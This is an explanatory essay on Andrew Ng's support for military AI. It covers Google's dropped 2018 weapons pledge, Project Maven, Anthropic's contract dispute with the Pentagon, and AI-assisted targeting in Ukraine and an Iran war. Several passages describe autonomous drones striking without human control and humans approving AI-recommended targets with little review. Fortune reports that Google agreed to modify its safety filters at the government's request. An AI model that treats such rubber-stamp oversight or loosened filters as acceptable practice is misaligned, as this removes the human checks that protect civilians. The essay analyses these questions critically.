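# Andrew Ng's support for AI in national defense and military uses

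## Google's weapons pledge and what Ng said when it was dropped

On 6 February 2025 Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who co-founded Google's AI research team Google Brain, said he was "very glad" that Google had changed its stance on military AI. He was speaking to the technology news site TechCrunch, on stage at the Military Veteran Startup Conference in San Francisco. Two days earlier Google had dropped its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Greenwood (2025), in *Andrew Ng backs Google's military pivot*, and Sultanli (2025), in *Google reverses its decision to not use AI in weapon technology*, both took the remark as praise for that decision.

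Ng believes that democracies should use AI to defend themselves and that technology companies should help. He had already made much of this case in *Does AI Have a Role in Warfare?* (2022), a letter to his newsletter's readers written after Russia invaded Ukraine. In San Francisco he also spoke about American service members, China, drones, and two attempts to regulate AI in the United States.

### Ng's career and interests

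Ng, born in 1976, is British-American. He ran Google Brain and directed the AI laboratory at Stanford University, where he is still an adjunct professor. As chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, he built an AI group of several thousand people. He also co-founded the online course platform Coursera and the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, which publishes his newsletter, The Batch.

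Ng no longer worked for Google when he commented on its principles, but he has other ties to military research. In the 2022 letter he disclosed that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded his early work on deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks that underlies most current AI. DARPA also funded his early work on drone helicopters. During the American war in Iraq, when roadside bombs were killing soldiers and civilians, he "spent time thinking" about how computer vision (software that recognizes objects in images) could help robots dispose of the bombs, though he does not say that he built such a robot.

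Ng also has a business interest in AI generally. Fortune (2018) described his AI Fund as an effort to foster a new generation of AI companies. Anyone who starts AI companies stands to gain from a bigger market for AI, and armed forces are part of that market. This interest and the DARPA funding are both relevant to weighing what he says, but neither proves his motive, and Ng brought up the DARPA funding himself.

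### Project Maven and the staff protest

Google made its 2018 promise after a dispute over a single contract. In April 2017 the US Deputy Secretary of Defense, Bob Work, set up a team to bring machine learning into military intelligence more quickly. Drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Work's memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), gave the team the narrow first job of supplying software to detect and classify objects in the footage and alert analysts, in support of the campaign against the Islamic State group.

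Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, the team's chief, described the plan at a technology conference in 2017. According to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, he said the software would look first for 38 classes of object. He hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work as before. He said AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". He also said the Pentagon could build the planned system only with commercial partners.

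Google became one of them that September. Its contract let the Pentagon use Google's AI tools to analyze drone footage. The work looked like routine image sorting, but many employees worried about what the images were for. In *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, an article for the Arms Control Association, Castelino (2018) described the stronger form of the worry, that software that finds objects in drone video could improve the targeting of strikes and could later help lead to drones that strike without a human decision.

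By early April 2018, more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work. "Google should not be in the business of war," they wrote, as quoted in eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018). The number of signatories later reached about 4,000. CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank that publishes on defense, put Google's workforce at 85,000, so fewer than one employee in twenty signed. At least a dozen employees resigned, and more than 1,000 academics signed a separate petition.

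The protest still succeeded. On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, told her staff that the contract would lapse in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven". Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reports that her division was still pursuing a multibillion-dollar Pentagon cloud contract.

Project Maven continued without Google. In March 2026, CNAS's *Project Maven* (2026), introducing an event on the program's history, reported that AI systems developed from it had helped identify and prioritize thousands of targets in American strikes on Iran. Cukor had always wanted AI to help locate and target enemies, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas project, in its account of a book on Maven by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. His reassurance in 2017 was only about timing. The protesters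 were broadly right about where the program was going, but Google's departure did not stop it from getting there, so people who think companies should stay involved can point to the same history.

### What Google promised in 2018

Google published its AI principles on 7 June 2018, six days after Greene spoke to her staff. Pichai listed seven objectives, such as being socially beneficial and being accountable to people. He then listed four kinds of AI that Google would not design or deploy:

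- technologies likely to cause "overall harm". Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, and would add safety constraints;
- weapons, and anything else where the "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people";
- surveillance tools, which Google defined as technologies that "gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms";
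- anything whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

The weapons pledge refers to Google's bars on weapons and surveillance, which did not rule out other work with the military. In the same post, Pichai said Google would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and would look for more such work.

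It was also unclear how much the pledge ruled out. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that Google had not specified which weapons have injury as their principal purpose, or whose norms on surveillance it meant. Maven is a hard case because the principal purpose of software that labels vehicles in a video is labeling, even if an officer then uses the labels to choose what to bomb. Google did not say whether such software would "directly" facilitate injury, and Castelino doubted that the principles would keep Google out of another program like Maven. The copy of the list on Google's website, *AI Principles*, also ended with a warning that it "may evolve".

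Campaigners welcomed the pledge anyway, including the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban on autonomous weapons. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human action.

### What replaced it

On 4 February 2025 Google published new principles without the list. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change in a blog post that day, *Responsible AI*. Their first reason was that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use, and that democratic governments, the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization had published frameworks for using it safely. Much less guidance was available when Google wrote its original rules in 2018.

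Their other reason, which is close to Ng's own position, was geopolitical. Countries are competing for leadership in AI, they wrote, and "democracies should lead in AI development", guided by freedom, equality and respect for human rights. They said companies and governments that share those values should therefore work together on AI that protects people, promotes growth and "supports national security".

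Hassabis and Manyika's blog post made a general case for working with democratic governments but did not mention weapons or the removal of Google's pledge. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reports that when the news agency AFP asked about the removal, a Google spokesperson referred it to the same post.

The revised text, also titled Google's *AI Principles*, has three headings, which are bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The blog post mentions democracy and national security, but the revised text does not. The table compares the revised text with the 2018 list.

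| Subject | Google's list of 2018 | Google's principles of February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall harm | No technology likely to cause it; where there is a material risk, benefits must substantially outweigh risks | Likely overall benefits must substantially outweigh foreseeable risks |
| Weapons | None whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people | No mention |
| Surveillance | None that violates internationally accepted norms | No mention |
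| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles | "Appropriate human oversight" and due diligence, to align with widely accepted principles |

### What the deletion changed

Under its 2018 principles, Google weighed a project's benefits against its risks and also rejected any project in a forbidden category. It would have rejected a missile guidance system, however much the system might help an ally under attack. Google has since dropped the forbidden categories but still weighs benefits against risks. Hassabis and Manyika added that Google would consider whether a customer needed custom research or was buying widely available technology, and that its work would stay consistent with international law and human rights. International law permits many weapons, though, so that commitment does not replace the old ban.

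The deletion did not commit Google to building any particular weapon. It also changed nobody's legal duties, because Google had imposed the ban on itself and could lift it at any time. The Maxwell School's *Himmelreich Quoted in Defense One Article on Google's Return to Defense AI* (2025) excerpts an article in the magazine Defense One, which concludes that the Pentagon, rather than any single company, must be the main regulator of how the American military uses AI in combat.

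Critics thought the change was significant. Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, said in The Boston Globe's *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* that Google would "probably now work on deploying technology directly that can kill people". In *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025), published the day Ng spoke, Human Rights Watch accused the company of backtracking. Mary Wareham of the same organization had coordinated the campaign that welcomed the pledge in 2018.

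Mitchell's prediction has proved only partly right. Google later agreed to an AI contract with the Pentagon, and in 2026 some of its own researchers objected. Fortune (2026) quotes Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, who said he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. Turner said Google accepted that it "can't veto usage" and agreed to modify its safety filters at the government's request. This is one opponent's account, but if it is accurate, which weapons Google would agree to build now matters less than whether it has any say once the military has its models. Ng's remark came more than a year before these objections, so it cannot count as approval of the terms.

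### The surveillance half of the pledge

Most of the argument in February 2025 was about weapons, but Google dropped its ban on surveillance at the same time. EPIC, an American privacy group, objected to both changes in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). It said the new wording was vague enough to allow sensitive surveillance work and asked Google to honor its earlier commitments.

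When Ng said he was glad about Google's "stance", he mentioned neither weapons nor surveillance. His 2022 letter does not discuss surveillance either. Its argument is about self-defense against armed attack, which does not by itself justify surveillance that breaks international norms. The letter may even be a reason to oppose such surveillance, since Ng wants to protect "democracy and civil liberties", and surveillance of that kind is a familiar threat to civil liberties. The safest reading is that he welcomed Google's return to defense work, which leaves open what he thinks of the rest.

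### Signed letters, editorial notes and remarks on stage

The Batch requires similar care because it carries two kinds of opinion. Ng's letters, which open with "Dear friends", use the first person and end with his name, are direct evidence of what he thinks, including his doubts. In the 2022 letter, he explained that he had said little about military AI before because he did not want to add to the spread of AI arms. He also sympathized with colleagues who want nothing to do with military work.

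The newsletter's news items end with a short, unsigned comment headed "We're thinking". The comment in *Google Joins AI Peers In Military Work* (2025), the item on the dropped pledge, asserts that democratic nations "have a right to defend themselves" and that their citizens have a responsibility to support those who go into harm's way for them. Ng may have written this comment, which agrees with his letter, but the "we" could equally be his editors. Such comments are therefore evidence of the newsletter's view but do not prove his. The comment discusses only warfare, although the item reports that Google lifted the bar on surveillance too.

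The news part of the same item includes context missing from Ng's remark. Google changed its policy after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, which had all removed restrictions on military uses in 2024. The 2018 pledge had set Google apart from Amazon and Microsoft from the start. Google had also been expanding its defense work while the pledge was in force, building on a $1.3 billion contract with Israel.

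Ng's remarks in San Francisco are certainly his own, and they specifically address Google's decision, which the letter could not do because it was written three years earlier. But they were a brief spoken answer, and journalists chose which parts to print. The letter is the better source for the reasoning behind them.

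## The argument that democracies should arm themselves with AI

Ng has never set out his case for military AI as a formal argument. Readers have to piece it together from the signed letter of 2022, the unsigned editorial note that The Batch ran when Google dropped its weapons pledge, and his remarks in San Francisco that month. These sources contain four premises for the conclusion that democracies should arm themselves with AI and that technology companies should help. Two, about enemies' access to AI and competition with China, are largely predictions that recent wars can help test. The other two, about self-defense and what citizens owe to soldiers, are moral claims.

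### 1. Opponents of democracy will get AI whatever anyone does

In *Does AI Have a Role in Warfare?*, Ng pointed out that Russian drones contained parts made in the United States and Europe. He suspected that they also ran open-source software that AI researchers like him had contributed to. Governments were trying to control exports of advanced chips, but he thought "the prospects are dim" for keeping such technology from people who would use it to do harm. He therefore saw "little choice" but to make sure that "the forces of democracy and civil liberties" had the tools to protect themselves.

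Later reports from Ukraine support him. In August 2026, *Russia Now Using Fully AI-Controlled Drones to Kill Ukrainian Civilians* (Tangermann, 2026) described Russian drones that, according to Ukrainian commanders, an experimental AI system pilots without human help. The drones run on chips from Nvidia, the American company whose processors power much of the world's AI.

The obvious objection is that export controls can be worth having even if they leak, because making chips scarcer or more expensive can delay an enemy's program and reduce the number of weapons it builds. In the main test case, China, The Batch (2026) reported in March that domestic chips did not yet rival Nvidia's, although the United States had been tightening its restrictions since 2022. The same issue also contains evidence for Ng's view. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the Chinese company DeepSeek had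 trained its newest model on Nvidia's most advanced chips despite the controls, though Reuters could not learn how the official knew. The newsletter concluded that the controls had largely backfired, because they pushed China to build up its chip industry.

Ng's best reply is that delaying an enemy only helps a country that uses the time. A democracy that builds nothing will be just as exposed when the enemy catches up, so export controls can supplement arming with AI but cannot replace it. His doubts about export controls are also strongest for drones, the weapons he was writing about, because a drone needs very few chips, and these are much easier to smuggle than the many thousands needed to train a leading AI model.

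However, the letter considers only one kind of denial, export controls. Countries could also agree not to build certain weapons. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and former Google researcher, suggested in 2023 that an agreement like the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 might be a good first step. Fortune (2023) noted that the convention did not prevent likely chlorine and sarin attacks in Syria in 2017 and 2018. It is also unclear that The Batch regards agreements as hopeless. Its editorial note on DeepSeek says export restrictions alone are not working and that the world would benefit more from "negotiated limits" and cooperation.

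### 2. Democracies have a right to defend themselves

This premise comes from the editorial note in *Google Joins AI Peers In Military Work*, which adds that refusing to engage with AI in military strategy "doesn't make the risks go away". Few people would dispute the right to self-defense, which Article 51 of the United Nations Charter recognizes for any member state that suffers an armed attack, democratic or not.

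A right to fight back does not settle which weapons a country may use, though. International law treats these as separate questions, and its rules on how to fight bind the victim of an invasion as much as the invader. Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) names three of these rules:

- distinction, which means attacking only fighters and military objects;
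- precautions in attack, which means taking feasible steps to check the target and spare civilians;
- proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military gain.

How armed forces can follow these rules when using autonomous weapons is unresolved. Governments have been discussing at the United Nations for about a decade whether they need new binding rules.

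A Russian drone attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 shows the difficulty. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) reports that the drones were beyond their operators' control. Their developers had trained the software to attack fuel canisters, and there were some near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded beside people running for shelter, killing three of them. Moffett calls this the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians. He thinks the civilians were not the target, but that treating all fuel canisters as targets is probably still a war crime.

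The same reasoning would apply if Ukraine had launched the drone, and Ukraine may have tried something similar. Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) summarizes a New Scientist report in which a senior figure in the Ukrainian defense industry described a test, about two years earlier, of drones set to destroy anything in a given area. Ukraine's right to defend itself is about as clear as any country's, but it has no bearing on whether such a drone can distinguish a soldier from a farmer.

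Ng can reply that he never said self-defense permits every weapon. In the 2022 letter he supports requiring human judgment, and he worries that this will not be enough. He needs the right of self-defense only to answer people who think AI researchers should do no military work at all. It does answer them, since much military work has nothing to do with autonomous weapons. The editorial note's remark about refusing to engage is weaker, because although the risks remain if a company stays out, they may not shrink if it joins in.

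### 3. Citizens and companies owe help to those who risk their lives for them

Ng made this point most forcefully in San Francisco, to an audience of mostly veterans. Many of them, he said, were willing to "shed blood for our country", and he asked "how the heck" an American company could refuse to help them. Kowatek's *Andrew Ng is ‘very glad’ Google dropped its AI weapons pledge*, a repost of TechCrunch's report, describes him as baffled by the Project Maven protesters. Soldiers accept danger to protect everyone, including companies, so he thinks companies owe them something in return.

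Meredith Whittaker, who led the protests as an AI researcher at Google and is now president of the messaging service Signal, took the opposite view. She welcomed Google's decision not to renew the Maven contract and said, in the words of the staff letter, that the company "should not be in the business of war". Taken literally, this is broader than the objection to Ng needs to be, because it could rule out software for clearing mines. It is enough to argue that people can owe soldiers support without owing them every product they ask for. Even under its pledge, Google continued to offer armed forces help with cybersecurity and veterans' healthcare.

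Companies also have obligations to their customers. Stanford CIS's *Google pledges not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* quotes 2018 remarks by Peter Asaro of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns against autonomous weapons. He said that Google's business relies on gathering data and that it needs people to trust it. The war with Iran later showed that military work can also put a company's infrastructure at risk. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centers in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. The US military uses Amazon's cloud service, and Iran said it had attacked the Bahrain site to identify the role of such centers in supporting its enemy. The Batch reported that the damage disrupted banking, payments and food delivery for civilians.

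The AI company Anthropic accepts most of Ng's premise but still refuses some military uses of its models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he believes in the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's models as already doing intelligence analysis and other work across the Pentagon. But Anthropic would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted terms that permitted "any lawful use", and Anthropic answered that it could not agree "in good conscience". On 4 March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that this would stop the department and its contractors from using Anthropic's products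 in their operations.

Jeremy Lewin, an undersecretary of state, gave the best argument for the government's side, and it also supports Ng's position. He wrote that technology deep inside the military must be under the control of elected and appointed leaders, and that "no private company can dictate normative terms of use". Voters can remove a government that misuses a weapon, but not a chief executive. *Anthropic and the DoW*, a commentary that quotes Lewin, replies that the Pentagon was entitled to end the contract if it disliked the terms but had no need to go further.

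Lewin's argument is about who controls a product once the military depends on it. It does not show that a company must sell the product in the first place, which was Ng's question. His remark gives companies a good reason to help soldiers in some way, but it does not show that Google was obliged to work on Maven.

### 4. Competing with China keeps America safe, and AI drones will transform war

In San Francisco Ng also argued, in TechCrunch's paraphrase, that the real key to American AI safety is making sure the United States can compete with China technologically. "Safety" here seems to mean security against another country. AI safety researchers usually use the term to mean preventing AI systems from causing harm through accidents, misuse or unintended behavior. Keeping up with China would not solve those problems by itself.

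Ng said AI drones would "completely revolutionize the battlefield", and events have largely supported this prediction. According to The Batch, swarms of drones in Ukraine, often coordinated with software and AI, have destroyed tanks and artillery. Iran sent large waves of cheap drones against American and regional targets in 2026, and the United States attacked with its own, including a system modeled on an Iranian design. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has also been urging Washington to buy AI drones to compete with China. Kowatek notes that Schmidt's company, White Stork, may supply them.

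The main objection is that each side's new weapons give the other a reason to build more, as the copying of the Iranian drone also shows. Human Rights Watch made this criticism of Google in 2025, saying that the company's executives talked about global competition and human rights together but gave rights a lower priority, and that this seemed bound to end in a "race to the bottom". It warned that civilians are at greater risk when armies rely on incomplete data and faulty calculations, and that accountability is harder to establish when software has contributed to a decision. It concluded that voluntary promises cannot replace binding law.

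An arms race can also weaken limits that everyone says they want. For example, if an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, a drone that finds its own target has an advantage, and an army under attack will be tempted to use it. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that such battlefield incentives will "completely push aside human targeting".

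Ng's supporters can answer that one company cannot stop an arms race by leaving it. In 2018, Asaro thought Google's withdrawal from Maven would slow a possible arms race over autonomous weapons. But the program continued, and companies such as Anduril, Palantir and Northrop Grumman did the military work that Google would not. This reply is strong, but it weakens Ng's appeal on behalf of soldiers, who lose little when Google refuses if other companies readily fill the gap. Ng can hold both positions only if Google's technology was better than what the Pentagon could get elsewhere. That is plausible for 2018 but harder to maintain now that several companies sell the military comparable models.

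Deterrence provides a better answer. If China builds AI weapons and the United States does not, China may be more willing to use force, and American restraint will not have made anyone safer. A treaty binding both countries could leave them better off, but each would need to know that the other was complying. Compliance is difficult to verify with AI because an inspector can count drones but cannot easily tell whether a software update will let them choose their own targets. The danger of an arms race is therefore a reason to seek agreements while competing, and Ng's premise does not rule out such agreements.

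### A war that a democracy begins

Ng's argument fits Ukraine well, since an elected government there is resisting an invasion. The 2026 war with Iran is a harder case because, according to The Batch, Iran's drone attacks were a response to an initial American bombing campaign. The United States was fighting alongside Israel, and American forces used AI to help select targets from the first day. The order of events does not settle whether the war was lawful, since a state that strikes first may still claim to be defending itself against an attack it expects, but anyone who calls the war defensive has to argue that this was so.

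In his letter to readers in the same issue, on 20 March 2026, Ng wrote about job insecurity and mentioned the war in a list of "flash points" that also included Taiwan and possible overinvestment in AI infrastructure. He wrote that the war is "leading to tragic civilian deaths", but did not say whether the United States was right to fight it or mention AI's part in it. The editorial note on the Iranian drone attacks comes closer to the subject. According to the note, AI recommendations do not remove the need to "weigh the moral and strategic consequences of using force", which supporters and opponents of the war could both accept.

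Ng's premises lead to different conclusions. The right of self-defense applies only if the war was defensive. The duty to soldiers seems to apply either way, because the people sent to fight did not choose the war and face the same dangers. The premises about enemies' access to AI and about China explain why a democracy would want these weapons, but not when it should use them.

Ng concludes that democracies should have military AI tools, but a military that buys a targeting system for defense can also use it in an attack, and the company that supplied it may have no say. In the 2022 letter, Ng asks for civilian oversight and checks on the legality of using automated weapons, but the government that decided to go to war would also be the one carrying out those checks.

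An elected government can still start an unjust war or fight a just one badly, so being a democracy does not ensure that a country will use military AI justly. Israel elects its government, yet in 2024 employees of Google and Amazon staged sit-ins against Project Nimbus, the two companies' contracts with that government.

Ng's argument therefore does not settle whether companies should help in a war like the one with Iran, and it would be wrong to cite him as supporting or opposing it. To settle this, he could say that companies owe help only in defensive wars, but then they would have to judge each war for themselves and sometimes refuse, as the Maven protesters wanted Google to do. Or he could leave that judgment to elected governments, but then he would be defending the arming of democracies for whatever wars they choose, a much more controversial position than the one in his letter.

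### Hinton and Li change their minds, up to a point

Two other prominent AI researchers have moved toward Ng's position. Hinton had long wanted an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and in October 2023 he told *60 Minutes* that governments should commit to not building battlefield robots (Fortune, 2023). He and Ng reacted in opposite ways when Google dropped its pledge. *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* (CBS News) described Hinton as particularly disappointed with the company.

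By June 2026 Hinton was less certain. "I think it's more complicated than I used to think," he told NBC News, explaining that "Ukraine is surviving because of drones", according to a summary of the interview in *Geoffrey Hinton rethinks AI’s role in warfare after Ukraine conflict* (Çıtak, 2026). The Executive Brief's summary, *Geoffrey Hinton says Ukraine made military AI “more complicated”*, quotes him as saying that where wars depend on drones, it is "very hard to argue" that any single country should go without them. Ng wrote something similar in 2022.

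But Hinton also said that human pilots fly most of Ukraine's drones, so the drones' success is a much better argument for letting a country under attack have drones than for letting the drones choose whom to kill. He called the situation "a mess" and remained uneasy about AI in war. He also said that only public pressure would restrain the big AI companies. He does not endorse autonomous weapons in either summary or say that he has given up on a ban, though he is clearly less confident that countries should try to prevent such weapons.

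Fei-Fei Li, who built the ImageNet database that helped set off the deep-learning boom, has changed her views on military AI less than headlines suggest. In 2018, when she was chief scientist of AI at Google Cloud, she said it was "deeply against my principles" to work on a project that she thought would weaponize AI. Yet in internal emails at the time, she supported the Maven contract and urged colleagues to keep any mention of AI out of the announcement. She evidently already saw Maven as different from weapons work.

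In November 2026 Fortune published part of an interview Li gave Walter Isaacson for his podcast. Gioino (2026), in *'Godmother of AI' once said weaponizing AI went against her principles*, quotes her as saying it is "hardly pragmatic and realistic" to imagine that new tools will stay out of military use. People have always fought with the tools they had, from stones to airplanes, and she expects them to use AI too. Li had just become chief scientist of the chipmaker AMD, so like Ng she has a commercial interest in wider use of AI.

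Her prediction supports Ng's claim that AI will reach armies whatever anyone does, but not his claim that companies have a duty to supply them. When Isaacson asked her which was the greater danger, military use of AI or technology companies' refusal to help, she declined to choose. She said that AI is sometimes necessary "to defend peace" and that people sometimes need to control it so that it does not hurt anyone unnecessarily. She did not say that she would now work on weapons herself.

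## The limits he would put on military AI

In the 2022 letter, Ng set conditions on his support for military AI and explained why he doubted they would be enough.

### The safeguards in the 2022 letter

Ng began with principles that other organizations had already written. In *Does AI Have a Role in Warfare?* he endorsed a human judgment requirement, a rule that a person must exercise real judgment over any decision to use lethal force. He took it from United Nations guidance, which does not bind governments. He also endorsed the five principles that the Pentagon adopted for its AI systems in 2020. In outline, they are:

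- responsible: people use AI with judgment and care, and answer for the results;
- equitable: the department tries to reduce unintended bias;
- traceable: staff understand how a system works and can audit its methods and data;
- reliable: each system has a defined use, and the department tests it for that use;
- governable: people can notice when a system misbehaves and switch it off.

Ng added his own requirement that military AI systems be open to review, auditing and civilian oversight. He also suggested protocols like those for nuclear weapons, which he credits with helping to avoid an accidental nuclear war so far. A plan to use automated weapons could trigger a check that the situation, legality and schedule meet strict criteria. The military would have to identify the people who may order their use and hold them accountable for it.

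The nuclear comparison has a weakness. Governments hardly ever have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, which no country has used in war since 1945, so the procedure can be slow and elaborate. But armed forces want AI partly so that they can strike many more targets in a day. Ng may have had this in mind when he wrote of "a plan" to use automated weapons, since one approval could cover a whole operation. However, the officials who approved the plan might then never see the individual targets, and his main worry was about how people approve individual attacks.

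### Approval without real review

Ng called the principles necessary but not sufficient. He gave the example of website pop-ups that ask visitors to accept all cookies. Most people click "accept" because the pop-up makes it hard to do anything else. A targeting system could similarly comply with the United Nations guidance by having a person authorize every attack, but give that person so "little context and time" that they approve whatever the software proposes.

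If Ng is right, an auditor who confirms that a human operator approves each strike would also need to know what the operator could see, how long they had to decide, and how often they rejected a strike.

Researchers call this habit automation bias, which means trusting an algorithm more than its reliability justifies. In Schneider's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview for the newsletter ChinaTalk, the political scientist Michael Horowitz ranked it as a greater danger than rogue drone swarms. Horowitz oversaw the Pentagon office that last rewrote the department's policy on autonomous weapons. He worries most about senior leaders who rely on software that summarizes the battlefield and recommends what to do, because the training and procedures for soldiers in the field do not necessarily apply to them. As an everyday example, Schneider said he had pressed the key for "yes"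 so many times when his AI coding tool asked for permission to act that he looked up a setting to stop the questions.

Careful human judgment can fail too. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan, where he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. He authorized his men to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. He immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

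Ramos still wants people to make lethal decisions in ground combat, where soldiers have to infer intent from context. He would let AI inform those decisions, and thinks software that flagged contradictions in his information might have helped him that day. His account supports Ng's demand for a named person who answers for each order. It also shows that such a person can take the decision seriously and still get it wrong if all the available information supports the same wrong conclusion.

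### AI targeting in the Iran war

The American air campaign against Iran in 2026 is the largest test so far of Ng's worry. US forces used the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built for targeting and logistics. The system grew out of Project Maven and includes Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

The Batch cited figures from two other publications on how much faster targeting has become. The Washington Post reported that the system helped select more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Army Times reported that in exercises the system cut the targeting process from 12 hours to less than a minute, and that a staff of 20 achieved results that had previously taken 2,000 people. Because the staffing figures come from exercises, they do not show how many people reviewed the targets in Iran.

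If 20 people each worked one 12-hour shift on the first day and did nothing but review 1,000 targets, they would have about 14 minutes of staff time per target. If two people had to check every target, each would have about seven minutes. A staff of 2,000 on the same shifts would have 24 hours of staff time per target, but they would spend much of it on searching and sorting that the software now does.

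Fourteen minutes may be plenty of time to confirm a missile launcher in open desert from a fresh image, but it is probably too little to find out who uses a building in a town.

According to The Batch, human analysts check the system's output in life-and-death situations. That would satisfy a rule that a human must be involved, but Ng would also want to know what information the analysts had, some of which may have come from the same software. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) says the Pentagon is reportedly using AI to recommend and rank targets and to evaluate whether attacks are legal. A legal check of the kind Ng proposed is worth much less if the reviewer relies mostly on the AI's assessment.

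The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, also cites reports that in 2024 Maven's algorithms correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time in good weather and 30 percent in snow. The software has changed since, so these figures are weak evidence of its accuracy in Iran. Evidence from Gaza is closer to Ng's concern. Media investigations found that Israeli forces did not sufficiently corroborate AI-recommended targets, partly because analysts were under immense pressure to approve them quickly.

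In the first wave of strikes on Iran, a bomb destroyed a school and killed more than 170 people, mostly children. US forces probably dropped it, according to preliminary findings. The Batch reports that outdated target data may have contributed, because the school had been part of a nearby naval base about 15 years earlier.

These findings do not establish that AI selected the school or that anyone approved the strike too quickly. Old data misled human planners long before AI. But a hurried reviewer would be likely to miss this sort of error. If the file describes a building as part of a naval base, the reviewer needs something independent to compare it with, such as a recent photograph. Ten more minutes with the same file will not help. Ng mentioned both context and time, and here context would have mattered more.

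### Anthropic's two exceptions

Someone has to impose Ng's safeguards. Google, as a supplier, tried to limit itself with its weapons pledge, while Anthropic tried to limit its customer through a contract that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

Amodei gave different reasons for the two exceptions. He said today's leading AI models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. He wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and he did not object to them in principle. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make these weapons more reliable, but it had not accepted.

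Ng opposed mass surveillance on civil liberties grounds, an objection that would hold even if the technology worked perfectly. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A contract that permits every lawful use would therefore permit this.

The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons, but would accept only the limits in American law. Its concern was control. The Batch (2026) says that after US forces used Claude in their January operation against Venezuela, Anthropic executives reportedly expressed concern to Palantir, which told the government. Anthropic later denied objecting. A commander could reasonably worry about a supplier that might object during an operation.

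In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) replied that no private company should take part in operational decisions. He said the two exceptions concerned broad categories of use, which both sides could settle in advance.

Horowitz thought the dispute over weapons was needless. He agreed with Anthropic that large language models are not ready for autonomous weapons, and said the Pentagon was not trying to use them that way. The disagreement over surveillance seems to have been more practical. According to The Batch, the Pentagon wanted to analyze commercial bulk data on Americans, including their locations.

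On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology within six months. Later that day Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk and said that military contractors could not use its technology. According to Amodei, the formal letter that arrived on 4 March covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

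Anthropic challenged the designation in court. According to the Brennan Center, it argued, among other things, that the Pentagon had violated its rights to due process and free speech. Amodei also wrote that the law behind the designation exists to protect the government rather than to punish a supplier, and requires the defense secretary to use the least restrictive means of protecting the supply chain. These arguments concern how the government may treat a supplier and do not settle whether Anthropic's limits were wise.

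Other suppliers accepted looser terms. Elon Musk's xAI agreed to "all lawful uses" of its model Grok in classified systems. OpenAI signed a contract within hours of the standoff, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the haste a mistake. The revised contract bars the use of OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the strength of that limit depends on rules that the Pentagon largely writes for itself.

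### Whether Ng's complaint covers Anthropic

In 2025 Ng asked how an American company could refuse to help the country's soldiers. Anthropic does not fit that description well. Amodei says it was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. After its break with the Pentagon, it offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost until the Pentagon had a replacement.

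Its exception for weapons is also close to Ng's view. He wants human judgment in every decision to kill, so he would have little reason to object when a supplier refuses to remove it. The surveillance exception does not concern soldiers in danger, and Ng's letter lists civil liberties among the things that military AI should protect.

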